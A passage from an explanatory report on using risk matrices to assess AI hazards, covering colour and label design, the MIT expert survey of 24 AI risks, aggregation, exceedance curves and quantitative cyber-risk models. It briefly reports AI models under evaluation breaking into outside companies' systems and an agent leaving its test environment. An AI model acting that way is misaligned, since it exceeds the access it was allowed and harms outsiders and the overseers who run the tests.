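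The example colouring from the previous section shows how much this bias could cost. Suppose a safeguard limits the damage from hazard A to $9 million instead of $20 million. Hazard A moves one cell, from yellow to green, and the company saves $3.3 million a year in expected loss. Suppose also that hazard B had started at a probability of 8% and another safeguard cut it to 4%. Hazard B also moves one cell and the company saves $120 million a year, but the colour stays red. A board that wanted to see progress on the chart might choose the first safeguard.

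The leaflet doesn't give the size of the bias, so readers can't tell from it how much benefit people would give up for a change of colour. People might ignore a difference as large as the one between $3.3 million and $120 million, or colour might only affect close decisions.

The finding about numeracy is bad news for boards, since many directors are good with numbers. It is consistent with *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, in which 67% of people chose a certain deal over a risky one when the description spoke of jobs gained, but 59% chose the risky deal when it spoke of jobs lost. More numerate people were more likely to follow both patterns, so skill with numbers evidently doesn't protect people from being influenced by how a choice is presented.

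Red by itself probably has little effect on readers. In *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments*, players of an online game burst slightly fewer red balloons than blue ones (5.74 against 6.13 on average), which suggests red made them a little more cautious. But *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of research on colour and behaviour, reports mixed results for red. In one group of 50 results on red and test performance, 28 showed no effect. Replacing red with purple would therefore probably not fix a coloured matrix, because the boundaries between colours would remain.

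Shades of a single colour have boundaries too. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) reports evidence from wildfire maps that people take darker areas to be more dangerous. A designer who uses shading should make the worst cells the darkest, which also keeps the matrix readable when a director prints it in black and white.

### When colour stands for an action

The advice to drop colour is less convincing when each colour stands for an agreed action. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* describes the four colours of the UK Met Office's weather warnings: green for no severe weather, yellow for "be aware", amber for "be prepared" and red for "take action". Someone who pays special attention to the change from amber to red isn't biased, because the recommended action changes there.

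A board could agree in advance that a red hazard blocks a model's release until the directors vote on it, and that a yellow one needs written approval from the head of safety. The colours would then give directors information they couldn't get from likelihood and severity alone. The actions need to appear beside the colours, since colour schemes vary between organisations. Of the 99 English hospitals with five-by-five matrices in the survey described earlier, 23 used three colours, 70 used four and six used five.

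If a red rating blocks a release, the matrix's colours are a poor guide to spending on safeguards, because managers have a strong reason to buy whichever safeguard moves a hazard just below the red threshold, even if another would prevent more harm. The best arrangement is a coloured matrix for the release decision and a plain table of costs and savings for choosing safeguards. If a company wants only one chart and hasn't agreed what its colours require anyone to do, it should leave the colours out.

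### From the British public to boardrooms

About seven in ten participants in the flood trials had never used a risk matrix, and nearly all the rest used one only rarely or sometimes. In the second trial, about 370 people had some experience, and their results are probably a better guide to how directors would read a matrix. The larger labels raised their average score on the harder questions from 7.88 to 9.92, nearly as much as in the full sample. But their average on the basic questions fell from 4.79 to 4.31 out of 6, a bigger drop than in the full sample. A company that changes its labels should explain them before the meeting.

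Experienced participants didn't benefit from growing cells. In the second trial they averaged 8.33 on the harder questions with that format and 9.32 with the standard matrix, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that people who know the standard layout have to learn a new one before they can use it.

Education alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic. Many directors work with data less often than ecologists do.

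People who use matrices at work can have trouble with them too. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports a study in which researchers gave weather forecasters in Southeast Asia the numerical likelihood of a particular effect of heavy rain and asked which cell of a four-by-four warning matrix they would choose. The forecasters' choice of likelihood category depended partly on how severe the effect was. If a safety team moved hazard C up a likelihood band because the harm was so severe, a director who then combined likelihood with severity would count the severity twice. Numerical band limits make this mistake easy to catch, because anyone can check that 0.3% belongs in the 0.2–1% band.

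The forecasters chose cells, whereas directors and regulators mostly read a matrix that somebody else has filled in. Unlike the flood participants, they can ask questions, and a colleague may correct a misreading. But a director may have money at stake in a model's release, while the flood participants had nothing to gain from seeing a risk as small. Many directors will also have firm opinions about AI already, and in the climate experiments people's existing beliefs affected how they read the same words.

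For these reasons, the share of such questions that directors get right may differ from 58%. The advantage of proportional labels is more likely to hold for directors, because it was large and also appeared among people who had used matrices before.

A company can check with its own readers. Before a meeting, the board secretary could give each director the matrix and three questions. For the invented hazards, they might be:

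- Which hazard has the largest expected loss? (C)
- Roughly how many times as likely is B as C? (Thirteen from the estimates, or five from the band labels.)
- Would halving the likelihood of A or of B save more? (B, by $60 million to $3 million.)

A board of ten is too small to detect a modest difference between two matrix designs. But if four directors said A was the largest risk, the company would know it had to change the matrix. A regulator with hundreds of staff could run a randomised trial.

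### Layout rules

The rules below run roughly from the best supported to the least:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If bands grow by a constant factor, label them in proportion | Sutherland and colleagues found a large benefit in a randomised trial, including among people who had used matrices before |
| Print the range of each band on the axis | The climate experiments support this; the flood trials suggest a small benefit for matrices |
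| Keep ordinary cells if readers already know matrices | Growing cells had no significant advantage over standard ones |
| Leave colour out when readers are comparing safeguards | Sutherland and Protopopescu report a bias but not its size |
| Give all frequencies the same denominator | Pighin tested gambles, not matrices |
| Make the worst cells darkest if there is shading | Matzen tested wildfire maps |
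| Use colours for agreed actions, and print the action beside each | The Met Office does this, but the case for it on a board's matrix rests on reasoning, not a trial |

Sutherland and colleagues didn't compare ways of showing uncertainty or ways of showing a safeguard's effect, and they call for research on both. The lines and paired marks recommended earlier for showing disagreement among experts therefore still need testing with readers.

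## Where a matrix misleads about AI hazards

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when real estimates of AI risk go into a matrix. The researchers, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk might do over the next five years. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

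For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so 20 points for "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of harm at that level. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

### Twenty-four risks in one cell

All 24 risks fall in the 5–25% band of the UK's likelihood scale. The experts' highest estimate was 21.5%. When they assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, their estimates fell by no more than about ten percentage points, leaving every risk above 5% and none above about 12%.

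The survey's threshold for a catastrophe, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is also well inside the UK's top severity band. A matrix of these catastrophes would therefore have all 24 marks in one cell. Rating them over twelve months instead of five years wouldn't separate them, because at a constant rate, five-year probabilities of 5% and 21.5% become 1.0% and 4.7% a year, both in the 1–5% band.

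The matrix wouldn't show the effect of the precautions either. One of the risks is "competitive dynamics", a race in which developers release unsafe systems. The experts thought precautions would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%, but neither this risk nor any of the other 23 would move to a different cell.

A defender of the matrix could reply that the survey doesn't support a finer ranking anyway. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

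| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Most of the intervals overlap heavily, so a single cell is a fair summary of how these risks compare, but it does not adequately show what precautions achieve. The same experts rated all 24 risks with and without precautions, and the average severity of each risk was lower with precautions by a statistically significant amount.

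### Equal averages, unequal chances of catastrophe

Three of the risks in the table have the same average severity, 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. This can happen because the average is calculated by numbering the five levels 1 to 5. A risk certain to do "severe" harm (level 4) has the same average, 4, as a risk with an even chance of "substantial" harm (level 3) or "catastrophic" harm (level 5). On the survey's scale, the first would cost at most $10 billion, while the second would have an expected loss of at least $50 billion.

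The chart in MIT FutureTech's own *Severity × Likelihood* has the same weakness. It plots each risk's average severity against the probability that its harm is "substantial" or worse. In the worked example, the five severity levels, from lowest to highest, have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which give an average severity of 2.55 and a 50% chance of at least substantial harm. Probabilities of 20%, 30%, 35%, 5% and 10% would put the risk at the same point on the chart, although catastrophe would be twice as likely.

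The chart looks like a risk matrix, but its average severity already weights each level of harm by its likelihood. Multiplying the two axes to estimate expected loss would therefore count likelihood twice.

Journalists can also easily mistake average severity for the chance of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the five risks in the table above. It omits misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, even though misalignment had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. A director who sees a severity of 3.49 on a slide should ask for the probabilities behind it, because nobody can calculate the chance of the worst outcome from the average.

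### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy. Its limits for deaths and money are:

| Level | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
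| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

There is no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, a gap that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They originally started the top level at $10 billion, but raised the threshold after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to answer. One expert asked which level to choose for losses in the gap. A long outage in the invented hazard B, at $21 billion, would not fit any level.

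MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss therefore get the same rating, which equates each death with $100,000, less than a hundredth of the official US value of a statistical life. Hazard C, an AI-assisted biological attack that kills 150,000 people, would be only "severe" on the death scale, the same level as hazard B, which causes $3 billion in losses. An attack that deadly would probably also cost the economy over $100 billion, but it would reach the top level only if the assessor thought to count that loss.

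Experts also appear to have disagreed about whether to count a single disaster or the total harm over five years. In comments on cyberattacks and on fraud, experts put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion in five years. Both comments said AI-related losses had already passed it. On that reading, smaller losses can add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster. Another expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the harm would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing overall.

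Many categories in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey include losses that build up slowly across a whole economy, which weakens one of the project's main conclusions. Its *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, compares the survey's figures with nuclear power and aviation. Aviation limits apply to specific failures, such as one that stops a plane from landing safely. The comparison is fairer for weapons and cyberattacks, where a single event could do much of the harm.

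The percentages also need caution. Saeri and colleagues describe them as expert beliefs that nobody has checked against real frequencies, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line. The specialists they surveyed know AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasts. Those who volunteered may also be more worried than their colleagues, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournaments defined catastrophe far more strictly, with a threshold of around 800 million deaths.

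Saeri and colleagues consider their survey's averages to be within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. If the true figures were ten times lower, each risk would drop by one or two likelihood bands. A company that copies the survey's numbers into its own matrix should therefore include the survey's definition of catastrophe.

### Small risks add up

A matrix rates hazards one at a time, so it can make a long list of modest risks look harmless. Suppose a company has twenty independent hazards, each of which has a 0.8% chance of happening within a year and would cause a loss of $80 million. All twenty are green in the earlier example colouring, but the chance that at least one happens within the year is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or 14.8%.

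Each of the twenty hazards has an expected loss of $640,000, for a total of $12.8 million. That is more than twice the $6 million for hazard A (an AI agent breaks into another company's systems), which is yellow, and above the $10 million limit that the board in that example set for red. This can happen without anyone splitting a hazard into artificially small parts, because a company may face twenty different small risks.

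A matrix can mislead when it rates many hazards green without giving a total for them. The omission hardly matters for three or four hazards, but if there are forty, a director should ask for their combined expected loss. This is easy to calculate because expected losses can be added whether or not the hazards are independent.

People who use matrices can reasonably reply that green means routine controls are enough, not that a hazard can be ignored. One routine control, such as limiting what AI agents can access, may cover most of the twenty hazards. Users can also combine similar hazards before plotting them, as Talbot recommends. This is a good answer for a safety team that knows its routine controls, but it is less reassuring for a regulator, who sees twenty green cells from each of several developers and no cell showing their combined risk.

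Adding up the survey's risks can also greatly overstate the total. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against any such calculation, because the categories overlap and the risks affect one another. If every catastrophe could happen only as part of the most likely one, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The experts' averages are compatible with either figure, and a matrix would look the same in both cases.

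### Shared causes

AI hazards often share causes. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help people carry out cyberattacks, produce disinformation and develop weapons. If someone bypasses that model's safeguards, all three hazards become more likely at once.

Take the twenty green hazards again, but suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone publishes a reliable method of bypassing the safeguards. In a year when that happens, each hazard has a 10% chance of occurring. In other years it has a chance of about 0.32%. Averaged over both kinds of year, each hazard still has a likelihood of 0.8%, so its place on the matrix is unchanged:

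| | Independent hazards | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each hazard | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Total expected loss | $12.8 million | $12.8 million |
| Chance of at least one event | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| Chance of five or more events | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 460 |

The shared cause makes a year without any events more likely, but it also makes a disastrous year thousands of times more likely. The last row is the most important one for a company that could survive one $80 million loss but not five, and nothing on the matrix corresponds to it.

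A matrix that lists both a cause and its effects as risks counts some of the same harm twice. In the survey, "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics" are separate risks, each with its own chance of catastrophe. But a race between developers does most of its damage by making other harms more likely, such as the release of a model that helps terrorists. One expert called governance failure a direct cause of other harms, and another described the risks from interacting AI systems as more of a catalyst than a risk on their own.

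Readers can find shared causes by comparing the safeguards for each hazard. If the notes for six hazards all rely on the model refusing dangerous requests, a failure of that safeguard would make all six ratings wrong. Readers can also ask the safety team which single piece of news would change the most ratings.

The cells of a matrix would be the same whether or not its hazards shared a cause. The best defence of the matrix here is that shared causes also make risks cheaper to reduce. Saeri and colleagues observe that safeguards on the model itself can reduce many risks at once, so a team that sees the same safeguard listed beside six hazards has found a good place to spend money. But the team learns this from the notes on each hazard, not from the cells.

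### Ratings go out of date

Many companies review their risk matrices once a year, which may be too slow for hazards that depend on what AI models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

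At those rates, the tasks that models can complete become 7 to 17 times as long between one annual review and the next. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the most recent rate is uncertain. The MIT survey came out in June 2026, more than six months after the experts gave their final answers. If either trend held over that time, models could complete tasks about three or four times as long by the time the survey came out.

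Risk need not grow at the same rate as capability. In the earlier breakdown of hazard B's 4% likelihood, an attack by a serious group had a 20% chance of success. If better models doubled the chance of success to 40%, the hazard's likelihood would rise to 8%. If better safeguards also halved the chance of a serious attempt, the likelihood would return to 4%. Defenders can use the new models too. One expert in the survey expected AI agents to overcome any of today's digital defences within five years if METR's trend continued, but thought organisations able to improve their defences at the same pace would have some chance of resisting them.

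Even slow growth can make a band wrong within a year if the estimate starts near the band's upper limit. The time it takes is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(upper limit ÷ estimate):

| If likelihood doubles every | B (4%) reaches 5% after | C (0.3%) reaches 1% after |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 months | 1.4 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 21 months |
| 24 months | 8 months | 42 months |

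In all three cases, hazard B leaves its band before the next annual review. Hazard C does so only if its likelihood grows about as fast as capability has.

A matrix is suspect if it gives its own date but not the dates of the evidence behind it. A matrix dated this month may rely on tests of a model that the company has since replaced. A director should check which model the team tested and whether the company has released a more capable one since then.

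Users of matrices can reasonably reply that a probability for the next twelve months should already allow for the progress experts expect in that time. A careful team will do this, but by the eleventh month almost all of the rated period has passed, and the matrix contains very little information about the year ahead. Users can also point out that moving a mark to another cell takes a minute, whereas rerunning a detailed model may take weeks. That is an advantage, provided someone has the job of checking whether the mark should move.

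### Evidence and guesses in the same cell

Two hazards can share a cell even when one rating comes from thousands of records and the other from a guess. In the survey, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with precautions in place was 12% for three risks, though the number of experts who claimed knowledge of each subject differed: 34 for environmental harm, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 120 for dangerous capabilities.

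A larger panel doesn't necessarily have better evidence. Researchers can measure how much electricity data centres use, and cybercrime has a long record of losses. There is no record of catastrophes caused by an AI system's dangerous capabilities, so the 120 experts had much less evidence about them. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without historical precedents, including misalignment, and the experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. One expert gave a 40% probability to a catastrophe from governance failure, while the average was no more than 17%.

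The survey's estimate for the welfare of AI systems, which might matter if some of them could suffer, is even weaker. The severity scale had no place for harm to an AI system, and the experts' comments show that some rated harm to AI systems while others rated harm to people. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was still above 5%, so a matrix would put this risk in the same cell as weapons and cyberattacks.

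The stronger the evidence behind a rating, the less the rating should change after an incident. Suppose two hazards each have a likelihood of 4% a year per company. One figure comes from 40 events in 1,000 company-years of records. The other is a guess that the team trusts about as much as a record of one event in 25 company-years. If each hazard then occurs in the next company-year, the recorded rate becomes 41 in 1,001, or 4.1%, while the guess becomes 2 in 26, or 7.7%, and moves up a band.

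The evidence behind a likelihood estimate matters when a board can delay a release, pay for more tests or approve a small trial first, as it often can. These options are worth much more when the estimate is a guess, because a single test could change a guess a great deal but would hardly affect a recorded rate. The strength of the evidence shouldn't matter if the board has to make a decision now that it can't postpone or reverse. In that case, two hazards with a 4% likelihood and the same average loss have the same expected loss, and it would be a mistake to spend more on the better-documented one just because its figure feels more solid.

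A reader can usually tell a well-supported rating from a weakly supported one by asking what the team counted. For a well-supported rating, the team can name a set of events and a period. If experts only discussed the hazard and agreed on "unlikely", the rating may still be the best available, but the next incident could overturn it. A designer can largely fix this weakness by adding confidence ratings, as the UK register does.

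### The incidents of 2026

The MIT survey came out weeks before the first news that AI models under evaluation had broken into outside companies' systems, so it is a test of whether a careful assessment would have prepared a board for such an event.

None of the survey's 24 definitions mentions harm to outsiders while a developer is testing a model. Such incidents fit better under "dangerous capabilities" or "misalignment" than under "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues reserve "weapons and cyberattacks" for people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misaligned systems and from unintended failures.

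The survey gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe of all 24 risks, so a board that used it to decide where to look would have looked in the right place. But its 21.5% estimate was the chance of more than a million deaths or comparable harm, and nothing disclosed about the incidents suggests damage close to that. Axios reported that the breach of Hugging Face added to the debate about what could go wrong with AI. The breach is weak evidence about the 21.5% estimate, since an expert who had put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% could also have expected break-ins.

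The survey gives no probability for the event that happened. Hazard A comes close to it, and at $20 million it would be "substantial" on the survey's scale. If a company had rated that scenario in 2025 for models under test, the board could now compare that rating with what happened. A broad category such as "dangerous capabilities" covers so many outcomes that almost no incident could show its rating to be wrong.

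Defenders of broad categories can reply that nobody can list every scenario in advance, and that a broad row can at least include unexpected ones. A list of narrow scenarios written in 2025 might have omitted break-ins during testing. The survey was also meant to set priorities among risks, which doesn't require forecasting particular incidents. One survey can't show how common the omission was, and some companies may have had a suitable entry in unpublished matrices.

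Directors can run the same test on their own company's matrix. They can ask the safety team to place three AI incidents from the past year, at any developer, in the matrix and say how each row was rated the day before the incident. If an incident has no row, the team should add one. If it fits only in a row as broad as "misuse" or "loss of control", the team should add a narrower scenario beneath it, with its own likelihood, so that later incidents can be used to check the rating.

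## What to show beside the matrix, or instead of it

A company can fix many of a matrix's weaknesses by adding a few figures to the same page. Other weaknesses call for a different method, which can take specialists months. These are the main options, with rough costs:

| Option | What it adds | Extra work | Worth it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with an interval | The size of the risk and the doubt about it | Minutes, if the team has made estimates | Nearly always |
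| Strength-of-evidence rating | How easily new findings could change the estimate | Minutes | The board could wait or pay for more tests |
| Exceedance curve | The combined risk from all hazards | Hours, or days if losses vary a lot | There are many hazards, or a limit on large losses |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A wide search for hazards and a record of assumptions | Several specialists, for a long time | The company is about to release a much more capable model |
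| Quantitative risk model | A range of losses for one scenario | Weeks or months | Safeguards are expensive and similar events are on record |
| Dark speculation | Scenarios nobody has listed | Permanent teams of writers and underwriters | The worst losses may come from something new |

### An exceedance curve for the three hazards

An exceedance curve gives the probability of losing at least each amount of money. To build one for the invented hazards, assume that A, B and C are independent, that each happens at most once in the twelve months and that each always costs the same. For any amount, find the hazards that cost at least that much and calculate the chance that one or more of them occurs:

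| Loss of at least | Hazards that large | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | A, B and C | 1 − 0.7 × 0.96 × 0.997 | 33% |
| $1 billion | B and C | 1 − 0.96 × 0.997 | 4.3% |
| $1 trillion | C | 0.003 | 0.3% |

On a graph, the curve is a staircase with three steps. The probability is 33% up to $20 million, 4.3% from there to $3 billion and 0.3% from there to $2 trillion. The loss axis must be logarithmic to fit all three, and many readers struggle with logarithmic scales, so most boards will do better with the table.

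The curve is most useful for enforcing a limit on large losses. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 0.5% chance per year of losing $10 billion or more. If each hazard is assigned a single loss, only hazard C is that large, and its 0.3% chance is within the limit. But hazard B's $3 billion loss is an average that includes a 0.4% chance of a long outage costing $21 billion. Entering the long outage separately raises the total probability to 0.7%, which exceeds the limit. Analysts should build the curve from the range of possible losses, not from averages. If experts have spread 100 points across levels of harm, as in the MIT survey, the analyst can add up the points from the most severe level down.

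An exceedance curve also shows the benefit of a safeguard that leaves a hazard in the same cell. Halving B's likelihood lowers the chance of losing at least $1 billion from 4.3% to 2.3%.

To capture shared causes, the analyst should plot the total loss for the year instead of the largest single loss. In the earlier example of twenty green hazards, the matrix was the same whether or not the hazards shared a cause. But a shared cause would make the curve much higher at $400 million, the cost of five events.

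Some companies will want a single figure from the curve. Ziosi and colleagues list value at risk and conditional value at risk among the available measures. The 99% value at risk is the amount that total losses will not exceed in 99 years out of 100, about $3 billion for the three hazards. Hazard C could cost ten times as much without changing this figure, because its likelihood is below 1%. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, about $600 billion here. This makes it the better measure for catastrophic hazards, though nearly all of the $600 billion comes from the estimate for C, the least certain of the three.

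### Asking for an interval and printing it

The quality of an interval depends on the question used to elicit it. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert was that the truth lay between them. One expert might answer "2–6%, and I'm 60% sure", and another "1–15%, and I'm 90% sure". Fitting a probability distribution to each set of answers lets the team state every range at the same confidence level.

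The experts weren't equally good at judging their own uncertainty. Someone who disagrees with the rest of a well-informed group has a reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues tested whether the nine experts did this, using a correlation that would be 1 if an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. This is a reason to combine several experts' ranges instead of relying on one, although it doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could have been wrong.

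The printed interval should include its level of confidence and use round numbers, as in "4% (90% interval: 0.5–15%)".

Expected loss needs its own interval. Suppose the invented intervals given earlier for A, B and C are all 90% intervals, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and that errors in likelihood and average loss are independent. For hazard B, the likelihood interval spans a factor of 30 and the severity interval a factor of 70. Squaring the logarithms of 30 and 70, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the logarithm of about 230. The 90% interval for expected loss therefore spans a factor of about 230, from about $5 million to $1 billion. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a range that is too wide, from $1.5 million to $3.2 billion, or a factor of 2,100.

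The same method gives about $1 million to $25 million for A and $20 million to $40 billion for C. The intervals for B and C overlap, and on these assumptions B's expected loss has about a one-in-six chance of being larger than C's. A director who saw only $120 million for B and $6 billion for C would think the order was certain.

### Rating the strength of the evidence

A narrow interval can rest on weak evidence, for example if five experts have all read the same report. A separate rating can tell the reader what kind of evidence the estimate comes from. A simple scale might have three levels:

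| Rating | What the team had |
|---|---|
| Counted | Records of the same kind of event, and of how often it could have happened |
| Adapted | Records of similar events, which the team adjusted for the differences |
| Judged | Expert opinion, with no close record |

Likelihood and severity need separate ratings. For hazard A, a break-in by an AI agent, severity could be rated "counted" because companies have long records of what break-ins cost. Likelihood would only be "adapted" until developers report how many tests they run and how many agents escape. Hazard B would be rated "adapted" for both likelihood and severity, and hazard C "judged" for both.

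The rating shouldn't change the hazard's position on the matrix. If the evidence for C is weak, the true risk could be much higher or much lower than the estimate, so it would be a mistake to move C down a band because nobody has proved the danger. The rating is most useful when directors decide which research to fund.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The method that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from nuclear power and aerospace still ends in a matrix, but the team does much more work before filling it in:

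1. The team records which version of the model it is assessing, how much access it has, which safeguards it assumes and what period the estimates cover.
2. It works through a list of what the model can do, what it knows, what it can connect to and which parts of society it could harm. For each item, the team imagines that item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asks what new harm becomes possible.
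3. It writes each scenario as a chain of causes, working forwards from the model or backwards from the harm.
4. It chooses a likelihood level and a severity level for the outcome, then looks up the pair in a table that gives a risk level from 0 to 9.
5. It puts the highest risk levels on a report card and keeps the reasoning in a log.

In the second step, the team considers harm from a model's skill as well as from its mistakes. Hazard A could involve both if an agent were skilled enough to break into a company but failed to notice that it had left its test environment.

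The method puts the three invented hazards in the right order:

| Hazard | Likelihood level | Severity level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (at least 1 in 10) | 1 (from $10 million) | 4 |
| B | 7 (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 2 (from $200 million) | 5 |
| C | 6 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 4 (from 40,000 deaths) | 6 |

It doesn't remove range compression. C's severity level covers 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths, so the expected number of deaths for a hazard in its cell could range from 40 to 35,000. The severity scale also seems to contain an error. Four of the six levels equate one death with $10 million, but level 4 starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is $1 million per death. A threshold of $400 billion would fit the pattern.

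The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that milder scenarios don't dilute it. As a result, a model with twenty level-5 hazards can have the same headline rating as a model with one. A second output counts the scenarios in each cell, which partly makes up for this.

The log is the best reason to use this method instead of an ordinary matrix. For every scenario, the team has to write down its assumptions, the quality of its evidence, its likely biases and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the team would record that figure, the test conditions and how far it relied on the figure. An auditor could then challenge one step without redoing the whole assessment.

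Wisakanto and colleagues offer eleven versions of the assessment, of varying depth, but acknowledge that the deeper ones may be too slow for urgent decisions. They also accept that two teams may not get exactly the same result. The method suits the release of a major new model better than a quarterly update to the board.

### Risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues go further and estimate a yearly loss in dollars. They built the nine cyber models mentioned earlier, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. Every model multiplies four factors:

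expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For hazard B, an illustrative version might have ten capable groups that each make one serious attempt every five years, with a 2% chance of success. That gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.04 successful attacks a year, or an expected annual loss of $120 million at $3 billion per attack. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success to 3%, the expected loss would triple to $360 million.

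The researchers used past incidents and expert review to estimate the baseline, in which attackers got almost no help from AI. They split the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

A simulation combined the estimates. In each run, it picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Mixing experts within a run would hide any tendency for an expert who is pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about the others. The results of many runs form a distribution of yearly losses, from which an analyst can draw an exceedance curve.

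In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the risk. It raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor dominated. Two of the models, in which sophisticated attackers sabotage a small or a large infrastructure facility, resemble hazard B.

The infrastructure results need particular caution because human experts estimated AI's effects in only one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, in two rounds. For the other eight models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. When they tried both methods on the ransomware model, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was sometimes more than ten times the AI's estimate. If the same gap exists for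 infrastructure, the infrastructure estimates are far too low.

The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, so the results don't show residual risk. A company would have to estimate separately how often its safeguards stop an attacker. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but a company can already use the models' structure to find out which factor its experts disagree about most, then pay for research on that factor.

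### Inventing scenarios and pricing them separately

Neither method can estimate the risk of an event that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose a permanent process for moving events from the third group to the second.

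The idea comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario gave the time of day and the wind direction, so each insurer could work out which of its customers would be affected and put a figure on its losses, even though no such attack had happened.

For frontier AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would receive a summary. The teams would repeat the cycle, each learning from the other's work. For hazard A, the writers might describe an agent that finds a forgotten password during a test, enters a supplier's network and copies its customer files. The underwriters could ask how many suppliers have such passwords and what the last similar theft cost.

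Carpenter and colleagues want the team that writes the stories to be independent of the team that estimates their probabilities. Writers who had to defend a probability might leave out anything that sounded far-fetched. People who have spent a month on a vivid story may also come to believe it, although every detail they add makes that exact story less likely. Estimating the probabilities independently can therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

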